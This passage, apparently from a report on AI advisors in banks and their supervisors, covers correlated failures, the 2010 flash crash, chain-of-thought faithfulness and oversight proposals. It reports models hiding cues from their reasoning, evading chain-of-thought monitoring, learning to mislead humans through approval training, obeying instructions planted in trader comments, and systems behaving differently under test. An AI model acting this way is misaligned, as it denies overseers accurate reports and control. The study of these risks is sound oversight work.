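Checks can also fail to add up inside a single bank. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, consider a lender that uses many AI components to approve or refuse loans. The three work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander. Some of the applicants have "thin files", meaning short credit histories, so estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain. A cautious component marks them down for this:

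score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

The local check requires a component to treat any two applicants with the same score alike. Every component passes, because each approves everyone above its threshold. But two applicants who are equally likely to repay can get different scores. If uncertainty is 0.30 for an applicant with a long credit history and 0.65 for one with a short one, the second scores 0.105 lower when λ, the weight the component puts on caution, is 0.3, and 0.35 lower when λ is 1.

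In the simulation, 200 such components assessed two equally creditworthy groups over 400 steps. They all received the same signal about losses on the bank's loans and became steadily more cautious. The difference between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points without any violation of the local check. In a second version, a monitor measured this difference and, whenever it passed 5 points, restricted a tenth of the components and applied a correction. This held the difference at 5.2 points.

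The sizes mean little, since the components were formulas programmed to become more cautious, and the monitor received the true difference without delay. The simulation may also be weaker evidence about interaction than its title suggests. An auditor would have found the problem by comparing one component's approval rates for the two groups, without looking at the other 199 components. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues themselves describe it mainly as a case of shared signals and unequal data quality. The problem in the bond example is harder to fix, because no test of one bank's plan alone could reveal that the banks' plans are incompatible.

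### How a run could take minutes

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use game theory to argue that AI will make financial crises faster and more severe. In a later article for the Systemic Risk Centre, they explain that banks try to make a profit on almost all days, but in a crisis they switch to trying to survive, which can mean selling assets, hoarding cash and refusing to lend. Banks have behaved this way since at least 1763, but AI lets them detect a shock, work out their options and act more quickly.

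The next step in the argument is strategic complementarity, which means that one party's move makes the same move more attractive to the others. Suppose ten banks each hold 100 million euros of the same bond. A bank that sells at once gets 97 million. A bank that holds on gets 103 million if nobody else sells, and 2 million less for every other bank that does. If k other banks sell, the gain from selling is, in millions:

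97 − (103 − 2k) = 2k − 6

Holding is better for a bank if fewer than three others sell, and selling is better if more than three do. The outcome is therefore stable whether all ten banks hold or all ten sell, but each bank is 6 million worse off if they all sell. An advisor that recommends selling during the run is still doing its job, because its bank would end up with only 85 million if it were the only one to hold. In ordinary trading, sales by some investors usually have the opposite effect, because they lower the price and make buying more attractive to others.

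Banks' advisors can observe prices and trading volumes, infer that others are selling, and raise their estimates of k. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that this requires no communication and is legal. Advisors built on similar models may also reach the same conclusion at almost the same time.

Real banks differ in how many sales they can tolerate. Suppose the first sells because of bad news, the second after seeing one sale, the third after seeing two, and so on up to the tenth. If each bank needs a day to meet, the run takes nine days, and a central bank has time to step in. If each advisor reacts and sells within ten minutes, the run takes an hour and a half.

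The outcome also depends on what the banks' advisors expect the central bank to do. If the central bank could guarantee that any bank that held on would end up with at least 98 million, no bank would gain by selling for 97 million, so nobody would run. The guarantee might then cost nothing, but it works only if the advisors predict that the money will arrive in time. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore argue that the likelihood of a crisis depends on how well the authorities use AI, and they suggest automatic lending facilities.

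The weakest step is the assumption that banks will let AI sell on this scale without a person's approval, since the firms in the Bank of England and FCA's survey mostly used agents to support people's decisions. A treasurer who has to approve each sale slows the run, though perhaps not by much if the advisor's screen shows that other banks are already selling.

### Why calm markets may mislead

Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to make ordinary days calmer, because it smooths out minor fluctuations. Supervisors could mistake this calm for safety. Suppose a market's daily price changes have a standard deviation of 1%. Banks adopt AI, and typical changes fall to 0.5% on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day the price falls by 20%. The standard deviation over all 1,000 days is about:

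√(0.999 × 0.5² + 0.001 × 20²) ≈ 0.81%

By this common measure, the market has become calmer even with the crash included. A given year of 250 trading days has a 78% chance of containing no crash, and the market then looks twice as calm as before. A bank that sets its safety margin by last year's volatility would then cut the margin just as the risk of a crash had grown. Statisticians say such a market has a fat tail, meaning that extreme changes are much more common than you would expect from the everyday ones.

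### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading produced a crash on 6 May 2010. Major US stock indices were down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5 to 6% and recovered, all within minutes. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their staffs' joint findings that September.

The official account begins at 2:32 p.m. New York time, when a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in 20 minutes. The company had sold as many contracts once before with methods that also took price and time into account, and that sale took more than five hours.

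High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then began to pass them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A rule based on volume cannot distinguish such trades from real demand. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program that sells 9% of volume raises its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if no new buyer has arrived.

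By 2:45 p.m. the number of waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of its level at the start of the day. The exchange's own software then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and prices stabilised, but individual shares and funds kept falling for longer. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that several market participants did not believe the mutual fund's sale had caused the crash. Waddell & Reed, which the press widely named as the seller, had said in May that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

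Later research mostly disagreed about why there were too few buyers. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade to compare 6 May with the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders' holdings responded to price changes during the crash the same way as on ordinary days. All the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed 75,000. An earlier version of the study concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of others. A regulator that compared each high-frequency trader's conduct with its conduct earlier that week might well have found nothing wrong.

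Menkveld and Yueshen offer a different explanation in another paper called *The Flash Crash* (2019). Some traders make money by buying a share or contract where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, which normally connects markets. If they stop, a large seller in one market can reach only the buyers there. According to INSEAD Knowledge's account of the research, prices stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and the shares whose prices stopped matching first were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

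A trader also deliberately manipulated the market that day. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that Navinder Sarao admitted placing large sell orders that he did not intend to complete. They made up 20 to 29% of all the sell orders waiting in the market, and a court found that they had contributed to the shortage of buyers relative to sellers. Sarao cancelled the main block about five minutes before the worst of the crash, and he also manipulated the market on at least 11 other days, none of them known for a crash. So his orders probably made the market more fragile but were not enough to cause the crash on their own. The crash is therefore an imperfect example of harm from systems that all obeyed the rules, though most of the programs involved seem to have done what their owners intended.

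Today's advisors differ from the 2010 programs in ways that could help or hurt. The mutual fund's program followed one formula and could not react to a collapsing price, whereas an advisor built on a language model might flag the collapse and recommend stopping. But an advisor can also react to news, rumours and other firms' announcements, which gives many advisors more reasons to make the same recommendation at once. Most institutional advice also has no equivalent of an exchange that can pause trading for five seconds. If 20 banks' advisors all recommend cutting loans to the same industry, the effect builds up over weeks across thousands of separate decisions, and nobody can pause them all at once.

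### Could better-informed advisors steady a market?

Some of the best evidence for optimism comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper. Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded an asset of unknown value. Each trader received a private hint about the value and could see earlier trades. Herding meant ignoring the hint to follow the crowd.

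Four language models acted on their own hints in 61 to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, while the professionals did so in 46 to 51%. The models disregarded their hints because of others' trades in 0 to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models disregarded their hints for this reason, they traded against the crowd. This suggests that AI advice could prevent some price bubbles caused by people copying one another.

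The models relied too much on their hints and too little on other people's trades, which can contain useful information. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, the models sometimes followed the crowd where that was the better choice. A bank would probably give its advisor similar guidance. The models also made very few rational decisions when a red signal meant good news and a green one bad news, so they had not simply calculated the best response.

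Hansen and Lee say they do not study what happens when many firms use similar models, so their result is compatible with Danielsson and Uthemann's argument. Twenty advisors that never copy anyone will still sell together if they all receive the same bad news.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in a simulated market. An asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the traders were language models and programs that traded at random. When the information was sound, prices stayed closer to the true value as the share of language models grew. This held for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, each tested in a separate market. The models had an advantage, because they saw a signal of the asset's fair value and competed only with random traders. Still, the result shows that acting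 alike is not harmful in itself.

Ross and colleagues then gave every model the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the fair-value signal was 25 to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average gap between price and true value rose to five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. But the false comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether models follow instructions planted in what they read. The results give supervisors a reason to ask banks which news and data feeds their advisors act on, as well as which models they use.

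Adding more traders does not average out an error they share, which is also why Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. In a separate test of seven models on 64 trading scenarios, Ross and colleagues estimated that the variance of the error was 0.021 for one model and would be at least 0.010, about half, however many such models were averaged. (Here an "error" is any part of a model's trade that its response to mispricing does not explain, so some of these trades may have been sensible.) More capable models behaved more alike, but with only seven models, that trend could easily depend on one or two of them. Sharing a supplier made no clear difference.

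*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated agents that all reacted to one headline. With 200 agents running on a mixture of three models, the market crashed in 92% of runs, and with 400 it always crashed. Price-based trading pauses, which had helped in 2010, did not start in any of 300 runs. Deeper markets took more agents to crash. According to the study, 1,500 agents would be about 1% of the agentic trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, provided that they all traded the same company's shares on one model's decisions. That condition is demanding because real customers own different shares and give their agents different instructions.

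The simulations cannot yet be checked against real markets. *Agentic Trading*, a survey published in May 2026, found no studies of how large numbers of such agents affect a market.

Experiments give only mixed support for variety among advisors as a remedy. *Machine Spirits* (2026) put 15 language models into artificial asset markets and found that mixed groups could produce large price swings without any outside shock. Agents that were good at making money sometimes made prices more volatile. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. Simple Q-learning programs coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Language models had more varied beliefs, which made them coordinate less well and made the outcome harder to predict.

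The ten banks in the earlier example show why variety can either allow a run or prevent one. Their run continued because each sale made one more bank ready to sell. If the nine banks that had not received bad news had all waited for four sales, the first bank would have sold alone, even though those nine would on average have been quicker to sell than before. But the first bank would also have sold alone if the banks had stayed varied and the second had waited for two sales instead of one. To predict a run, a supervisor would need to know what makes each bank's advisor recommend selling, which a list of the banks' AI suppliers would not show.

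## Why is it hard to interpret and trace what passes between advisors?

To find out why a bank's advisor recommended something, a supervisor can examine the records, read the advisor's stated reasons or test the system. But the records are spread across several institutions, the stated reasons may be wrong, and the law restricts who may see either. Most evidence about stated reasons comes from laboratory tests. To explain why records fail to connect, this section relies on an analytical framework and applies it to an invented filing.

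### One filing, from loan file to decision

In the earlier example, a bank moved 500 million euros of loans into the safer class, which cut the capital it needed for them from 40 million euros to 20 million. Suppose the rules reserve that class for "secured" loans. Collateral fully covers 300 million euros of these loans but only partly covers the other 200 million. The bank's advisor counts any loan with collateral as secured, while the supervisor meant only fully covered loans. On the supervisor's reading, the bank needs 12 million euros for the first group and 16 million for the second. That makes 28 million in total, 8 million more than in the bank's filing.

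The table follows the filing on the generous assumption that both institutions keep thorough records. (US supervisors' questions to banks about audit trails suggest that they don't take this for granted.)

| Step | Record | Who holds it | What a person could reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank collects loan data | Contracts, collateral valuations, payments | Bank | Nearly everything that matters for each loan's class |
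| The bank's advisor classifies the loans | Instructions, documents, final classes, model version, some written reasoning | Bank, with the full reasoning perhaps only at the supplier | What went in and what came out, but not reliably why |
| The advisor drafts the filing and an officer signs it | Drafts, edits, lawyers' comments, time of signature | Bank | What changed between drafts, but not how carefully the officer read the last one |
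| The bank submits the filing | Totals for each class and an explanatory note | Both | What the bank reported, but not the classes its advisor considered and dropped |
| The supervisor's advisor reviews it | Checks, comparisons with other banks, a ranking | Supervisor, with the full reasoning perhaps only at its supplier | Where the filing ranked, and partly why |
| An official decides | A letter with reasons if there is an inspection, perhaps nothing otherwise | Supervisor, and the bank if there is a letter | The official's stated reasons, if any |

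The filing is the only record that both institutions hold from before the decision, and it reduces thousands of pages of loan files to one total and a short note. An investigator who starts with the supervisor's records can trace back to that total, but has to ask the bank for everything before it.

Even the bank may have only a summary of its own advisor's reasoning, because AI developers hesitate to release a model's full reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two reasons for this. Rivals could train their own models on the reasoning, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

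### Where the trail breaks

Reid and colleagues call the underlying condition cross-organisational opacity. By default, neither institution can inspect the design, settings or current state of the other's AI system, and each one's logs and monitoring cover only what happens within its own boundary. The supervisor can demand the bank's logs, but it has to know what to ask for, and a filing that looks normal gives it no reason to ask how the bank's advisor interprets "secured".

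The two meanings of "secured" are an example of what Reid and colleagues call semantic divergence. The supervisor's advisor multiplies 500 million by 4%, gets the 20 million in the filing and accepts the filing. Neither advisor has made an error by its own institution's standard, so neither produces a warning. A standard form would catch a missing total or the wrong currency, but the bank and the supervisor could still interpret a field labelled "secured loans" differently. A bank that noticed the difference could exploit it by saying nothing.

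If the shortfall comes to light two years later, investigators may fail to find its cause. Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. The records may be incomplete or scattered, as when the bank and the supervisor log the same filing under different reference numbers. They may be complete, but so tangled that nobody can identify the decisive step. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from several actions that were each reasonable. The example is close to this last case, because the bank's advisor applied a defensible reading, the officer signed a tidy filing, and the supervisor's advisor ran the checks it had. Better logs would help with scattered records, but not when no single step was decisive.

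Tracing the cause to a system doesn't establish who was responsible. Someone at the bank may have told the advisor to count partial collateral through an account that the lending and compliance departments share. The log would show when the instruction changed but not which department changed it. Reid and colleagues think existing identity standards could solve this problem.

Some patterns are visible only across many banks. For example, a supplier's update might lead the advisors of 60 out of 200 banks to start counting partial collateral, raising the share of loans in the safer class by 10 percentage points at each of the 60. Each of those banks sees only its own increase. The supervisor receives all 200 filings, but the average rises by only 3 points, which could also mean that banks are lending more carefully. If the supervisor knew which banks used the updated advisor, it would see a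 10-point rise at those 60 and no change at the other 140. Reid and colleagues call the lack of such a view a population-scale monitoring gap.

Testing could reveal the difference in meaning before it does harm, but neither institution can run the other's advisor. Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation in this position simulate the other side, for example with a second copy of its own agent, though they warn that such a test is less valid than a joint one. If the bank used a copy of its own advisor to play the supervisor, the copy would probably interpret "secured" the same way, and the filing would pass. A joint test could expose the difference, but only if the supervisor were willing to reveal what its advisor accepts.

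### Stated reasons and actual causes

Even if the supervisor obtains the advisor's written reasoning, that reasoning may not explain the result. Many current models produce a chain of thought, a text in which they work towards an answer before giving it. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), reasoning is faithful if the prompt influences the answer through this text:

loan file → written reasoning → class

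Reasoning is unfaithful if something in the prompt directly affects the answer and the reasoning leaves it out. A loan file might include the class the loan received last year, and the advisor might repeat that class while its reasoning discusses only the collateral. A reader would then be wrong about what decided the class, even if everything the reasoning said about the collateral were true.

Davies and Bearman describe three ways a model's text can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test. First, the text may justify an answer the model had already settled on, so testers plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it. Second, the model may need to write the text to compute the answer, even though the words do not describe the computation. Testers alter the text and check whether the answer changes as expected. Third, the choice of words may carry hidden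 information, in which case rewording the text should make the model perform worse. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading US developers reports a full set of such tests.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints. When a hint changed the answer, the worst model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 39.7% of the time and the best 89.9%. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that invited the model to be consistent with an earlier answer. Last year's class in a loan file is roughly this kind of hint. The rates also depend on the scoring method, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

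Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, though final answers may just have less room for it. The filing's explanatory note is more like a final answer than like the reasoning, so in either case a supervisor that reads only the note may be getting the less informative text.

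More encouraging evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model gives different diagnoses to two patients who differ only in age, a good explanation of the first diagnosis should mention age. Five other models made predictions with and without the explanation, and Mayne and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement it delivered:

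gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models tested. Most of the tasks involved classifying a person from a short profile, which is closer to classifying loans than answering exam questions is.

A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for it, even when those models were stronger. So a supervisor would probably learn more by asking the bank for the original explanation than by having its own advisor guess why the bank's advisor chose a class.

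However, 5 to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, again killing the four men. The first explanation does not look suspicious by itself, so a supervisor would have to compare the advisor's decisions on similar loans to catch such cases.

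Closer reading only partly solves the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) discusses two steps from one model's attempt at a geometry problem. In both, the model wrote that it might have made a mistake and began to check. One step left the probability that the model would reach its eventual answer unchanged, and the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Du and colleagues measured this by restarting the model about 50 times from each step and counting how often it reached that answer.

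AI judges that saw only the text found the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of what was possible. Further training helped them a lot when the final answer was wrong and much less when it was right. These results come mainly from small models solving maths problems, but they suggest that an institution can learn things by rerunning an advisor that it cannot learn from the advisor's written reasoning alone.

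This reasoning may also be getting less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor could, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found this mostly in tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also found that the model violated safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, so a model can become harder to monitor while its behaviour improves.

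### Explanations that please their readers

Institutions can make explanations less reliable by rewarding the ones that readers like. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared language models before and after training on human feedback. The training raised people's approval of the answers by 6 to 14% but barely improved their accuracy, and people accepted wrong answers more often. The models are old, but the same incentive exists wherever developers train on approval.

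A bank could create this incentive without intending to deceive anyone. Say its advisor writes 100 explanatory notes, of which 80 are accurate. Officials accept 70% of the accurate notes and 40% of the inaccurate ones, so they accept 64 notes, of which 8 (12.5%) are inaccurate. The bank's developers then train the advisor to write notes that lead to fewer questions, until officials accept 90% of both kinds. Officials now accept 90 notes, of which 18 (20%) are inaccurate. The advisor is as accurate as before, but officials are no longer more likely to accept an accurate note than an inaccurate one.

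The 2024 study also found that when models gave wrong answers, those trained with a better reward misled people far less often. For a bank's advisor, the results of full inspections would be a better reward than officials' first reactions, but inspections are much rarer.

### A machine language that people can read

Critch and Krueger proposed research on interpretable machine language, which would keep messages between AI systems understandable to people. In one version, a person occasionally tries to read a message from one system to another, and the sender receives a large penalty in training if the person can't understand it. The checks can be rare if the penalty is large enough. For example, if a private shorthand gains the sender 1 point of training reward per message and a person reads one message in 100, the penalty has to exceed 100 points to outweigh the gain. Alternatively, developers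 could keep the messages similar to human language, or have another program constantly test whether it can follow them.

Critch and Krueger compare this to business regulations that require companies to keep auditable communications, which make corruption harder but don't end it. They also warn that developers could accidentally train systems to satisfy human readers instead of giving them an accurate understanding, and that readable messages could contain hidden information. Testing the reader could reduce the first danger. An official could read the advisor's note on one loan and then predict how the advisor will classify a similar one, as the observers did in Mayne and colleagues' experiment.

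The proposal is harder to apply to a bank and its supervisor, because Critch and Krueger wrote it for several systems that serve one stakeholder. That stakeholder wants to understand the messages and can retrain the sender. Here, the bank trains the sender and the supervisor reads the messages. The bank wants the supervisor to understand the filing well enough to accept it, but has less reason to make the partial collateral easy to notice. The supervisor would have to set the standard for clarity and enforce it through the bank's managers.

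### Passing on numbers instead of text

Communication between systems also becomes harder to interpret if they stop exchanging text. As a language model reads, it stores numbers called keys and values for each piece of text in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. *KVMARK* (2026) describes teams in which an agent receives another's entire cache instead of a written message, and continues as if it had generated the contents itself. This has improved accuracy on tests of mathematics, common sense and coding, because nothing has to fit into a short message.

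A person can't read a cache. A model with 32 layers that stores 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values in each layer has 65,536 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). A 40-page loan file of about 20,000 tokens then produces roughly 1.3 billion numbers. Compression methods that keep 10 to 20% of the tokens would still leave about 130 to 260 million.

Such exchanges are simplest between agents that run on the same model. *Agent Primitives* (2026) limited its experiments to that case so that one agent's numbers would be valid input for the next. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) cites work on exchanges between different models, and on combining text with internal numbers to preserve more control. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes sending the numbers from only one layer, which reduces the amount of data exchanged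 but doesn't make it readable.

A bank and its supervisor are unlikely to exchange caches, because people must be able to read and sign a filing, and a cache could reveal much more about customers than the filing requires. The practice is more likely to spread inside each institution. If the bank's classifier and drafting tool run on the same foundation model, the classifier could pass its cache directly to the drafting tool. The bank would then have no readable record of what passed between them, so the supervisor couldn't obtain one by demanding the bank's logs.

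The bank could also have the classifier write a readable note. But if the drafting tool bypassed the note and worked from the cache, the note could be wrong without affecting the filing. The same shortcut makes written reasoning unfaithful. To rely on the note, the bank would have to make the drafting tool work only from the text, which would probably reduce accuracy, or find a way to interpret the cache.

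Most advisors probably still do much of their reasoning in text. Davies and Bearman note that nobody has confirmed that any leading model has replaced written reasoning with reasoning in internal numbers, although developers may have competitive reasons to make that change.

### What the law keeps apart

These technical obstacles arise because records don't exist, aren't linked to each other, or are misleading. Legal obstacles arise when someone has the information but is allowed to withhold it or forbidden to share it.

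Trade secrets can make an advisor's reasoning hard to trace. The supervisor can usually demand documents from the bank, but the bank can't hand over reasoning that its AI supplier never gave it. A supplier may refuse to explain how its product works, as SCHUFA did when it withheld the factors behind a credit score. The supervisor may be able to go directly to the supplier, depending on the supervisor's legal powers and the bank's contract with the supplier.

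Legal privilege protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers. If the bank's lawyers used the advisor to work out whether partial collateral was enough, that exchange may be the best evidence of how the bank reached its reading, but the bank may have a strong claim to keep it secret. If the same log contains routine classifications, someone has to separate them from that exchange before the supervisor can see any of the log. In the United States, a bank can give privileged documents to its supervisor without losing the privilege against other parties, which removes one reason to refuse.

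Data protection law limits how long the bank may keep customers' personal data and what it may use them for. A log detailed enough to reconstruct each classification contains incomes, debts and missed payments. If the bank deletes the log after a year, it will be gone when the shortfall is discovered after two. Sharing the log is also risky because, as Reid and colleagues point out, an organisation can't take data back once another organisation has them. The bank could replace customers' names with codes, but investigators would then need the key to match a log entry to a loan.

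Supervisory confidentiality protects other banks' data and the criteria for inspections. So if the supervisor's advisor ranks a bank's filing against those of 199 other banks, the bank can't check whether the comparison was fair.

Technical and legal obstacles need different responses. A court may be able to order a supplier to hand over a log, but that won't help if no log contains the reason for a decision. When a bank tells its supervisor that it can't explain a classification, the supervisor should ask whether no explanation exists or the supplier won't release it.

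### When someone challenges the decision

Suppose the supervisor discovers the partial collateral after two years and orders the bank to add 8 million euros of capital, and the bank appeals. The main question is what "secured" means, and a court can answer it from the rule and the loan files without knowing how either advisor worked. Preserving the original loan files is therefore more important for correcting the filing than preserving the advisors' reasoning.

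The reasoning matters more if the supervisor also wants to punish someone, because the supervisor must then establish whether the bank chose the generous reading to save capital or failed to notice that its advisor had adopted it. The bank's officer may say that the filing looked routine, and the supplier may say that the bank wrote the instructions. Two departments share the account that changed those instructions, and the lawyers' exchange is privileged. Even if all of this is true, the court might be unable to tell who was responsible.

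The bank can also point out that the supervisor accepted the same classification for two years, and ask what the supervisor's advisor checked. The supervisor can reply that accepting a filing does not mean approving it, and that its checks are confidential. Judges can sometimes examine confidential material in private, but this doesn't make the advisor's stated reasons a more accurate account of how it reached its conclusion.

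Holding the bank responsible for whatever it files does not cover mistakes on the supervisor's side. If the supervisor's advisor left the filing among the 190 that nobody opened, there may be no letter and no stated reason to challenge. The bank has no motive to complain, because its capital requirement was 8 million euros too low, and its depositors are unlikely to know that anything was wrong.

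## What would let people oversee the interaction as a whole?

Neither a bank nor its supervisor can trace a filing from the loan files to the official's decision, so an error that both advisors accept may never be discovered. Proposed solutions range from direct connections between the advisors to a line on the filing form that identifies the software used to prepare it. These proposals rest mostly on argument. Researchers have tested some of their components in simulated markets, but there seems to be no published trial connecting a real bank's advisor to its supervisor's.

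### Letting one advisor question the other

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*, proposed AI-to-AI links, which would let an authority's AI system query or test a firm's directly. Writing for the Systemic Risk Centre a year later, they called such links technically straightforward and suggested using them to test how banks' systems respond and to benchmark rules. To use these links, the supervisor would have to build a capable AI system and require banks to open an interface to theirs.

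A link could have exposed the two meanings of "secured" before the bank filed anything. The supervisor's advisor could send the bank's advisor 11 imaginary loans that differ only in how much of the loan the collateral covers, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The supervisor would put only the fully covered loan in the safer class, while the bank's advisor would put ten there. The supervisor would learn of the difference within seconds, without seeing any customer's data, instead of discovering two years later that the bank was 8 million euros short of capital.

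Links to many banks at once would allow a new kind of stress test. In the earlier example, 20 banks each planned to sell up to 250 million euros of bonds a day. Each plan passed the supervisor's check, though buyers could absorb only 2 billion euros a day in total. The supervisor's advisor could send all 20 banks the same bad news, add up the sales their advisors recommend, estimate the fall in price and send the new price back. Some advisors would then recommend selling more, and the test would continue until the recommendations stopped changing. The nearest precedent is the Bank of England's "system-wide exploratory scenario" of 2024, which let participants adjust their strategies as the simulated conditions changed. With software at both ends, an authority could run hundreds of scenarios overnight.

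The results are useful only if the bank connects the same advisor it uses for real work, and it has a reason to connect a more cautious copy instead. Volkswagen similarly admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced exhaust fumes only then. The supervisor could guard against this by mixing in some real loans from the bank's last filing, with the identifying details removed. If the connected copy classified them differently from the filing, the bank would have to explain why. This doesn't work for stress tests, because there is no past crisis to compare the answers with, and because the bank's treasurer may overrule the advisor when a crisis comes.

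### Could the bank study the supervisor through the same link?

A bank could use a link that returned verdicts to work out a supervisor's secret limit, though Danielsson and Uthemann do not discuss this in their Systemic Risk Centre article. Suppose the bank may submit draft filings, and the supervisor's advisor queries any draft in which the share of loans in the safer class has risen by more than the limit. The bank knows only that the limit is between 0 and 12.8 percentage points. It tries a rise of 6.4 points, then 3.2 or 9.6 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. After seven drafts it knows the limit to within 0.1 points (12.8 / 2⁷ = 0.1) and can file a rise just below it.

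Even when only the supervisor can ask questions over a link, the bank can learn from those questions. If 300 of 1,000 questions concern loans on ships, the bank can guess what the next inspection will cover. If a follow-up question arrives whenever an answer looks wrong, the bank can tell which answers the supervisor doubts, even without being told.

The supervisor could send every bank the same large set of questions, hide the ones it cares about among them, and delay its follow-ups for a few weeks. Extra questions add little work when asking and answering are automated. But if one supplier runs the advisors of 100 banks, the supplier can see which questions went to only one bank.

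The supervisor has to keep its method for choosing whom to inspect confidential, but not its interpretation of the rules. If the bank learns that "secured" means fully covered, the supervisor loses nothing, and it should have put that definition in the rule. A sensible link would therefore let the supervisor's advisor answer any question about what a rule means, but none about how the supervisor selects its cases.

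The link also gives the bank a way to influence the supervisor's advisor, because text that one language model writes and another reads can contain instructions, like those Ross and colleagues planted in comments to traders. A link that accepts only numbers and fixed codes would make this much harder, though the supervisor would then have to ask for explanations separately.

### Emergency lending that starts by itself

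At most central banks, emergency lending depends on human decisions and sometimes on committee meetings. Danielsson and Uthemann argue in the Systemic Risk Centre article that this is too slow for a run that takes minutes. They suggest automated facilities that could release money while the banks' systems are still calculating whether to sell.

In the earlier example of ten banks with the same bond, a guarantee of 98 million euros to any bank that keeps the bond may cost the central bank nothing if the banks' advisors count on it from the start. A surprise guarantee costs more the later it comes, because each sale takes 2 million euros from every bank that still holds the bond. After three sales, the seven remaining banks have 97 million each, so the central bank adds 7 million in total. After five sales, the five remaining banks have 93 million each and the cost is 25 million. Announcing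 the guarantee in advance is therefore worth more than introducing it quickly once sales have begun.

The facility works badly when the bad news is true. Suppose the company that issued the bonds is failing and each bank's holding is worth only 60 million, no matter who sells. Bringing all ten banks up to 98 million would cost the public 380 million, paying for the banks' bad investment. A program that has only price and sales data can't easily distinguish this from a panic. Officials find it difficult too, but they can at least look at the company's accounts. Banks that expect a rescue may also buy more of the risky bond.

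A cap on how much the program can release by itself would limit the damage. If it needed an official's approval to release more than 50 million, it could still stop either of the panics above by itself, but it could not pay for the failing company's bonds. The central bank could try different caps in a stress test run over AI-to-AI links. It would run the same scenario with and without the facility and compare what the banks' advisors recommend.

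### Four layers of monitors

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose a permanent structure of software modules in four layers. In the first, a monitor beside each model can slow the model down or cut it off within milliseconds, and records every intervention in a log that nobody can alter. In the second, a firm-level module combines the reports from all the firm's monitors and turns policies into checks the monitors can apply. In the third, a regulator's module collects anonymised data from many firms and can send them compulsory updates, such as a new stress test. Independent auditors run the fourth. Finance Magnates' *Taming the Agent* describes a check similar to the first layer's in Singapore's SAFR framework, which evaluates each action an agent proposes before the institution's systems carry it out.

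| Layer | Who runs it | What it could reveal about the "secured" loans |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor beside each model | Bank | A sudden rise in the share of loans in the safer class |
| Firm-level module | Bank | Whether the rise followed new instructions or a supplier's update |
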